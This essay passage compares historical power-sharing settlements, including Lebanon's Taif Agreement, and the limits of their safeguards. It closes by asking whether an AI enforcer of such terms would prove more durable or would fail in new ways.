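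The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end Lebanon's civil war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. It also set the goal of ending the division of power by religion but gave no deadline, and the three highest offices still go to the same communities. A scheduled review of the shares might have allowed the same correction earlier and without a war, but the Christian leaders who would have lost seats had little reason to agree to a review.

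These cases show how particular safeguards can fail, but they are too few to show which clauses work best. They are also famous partly because they ended in persecution or war, while settlements that adjusted quietly attract less attention. None of the three lasted a century with its original terms intact. Even the larger set of constitutions provides little evidence about longer periods, because only 14 of about 900 had reached the age of 100, according to The Local.

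All three settlements also depended on people with a stake in the terms. The French king was a Catholic ruler, Congress represented both sides of the dispute over slavery, and Lebanon's leaders each answered to their own community. An AI enforcer might keep to its instructions for much longer than any of them did, or it might fail in ways they couldn't, and we can't tell from these cases which is more likely.
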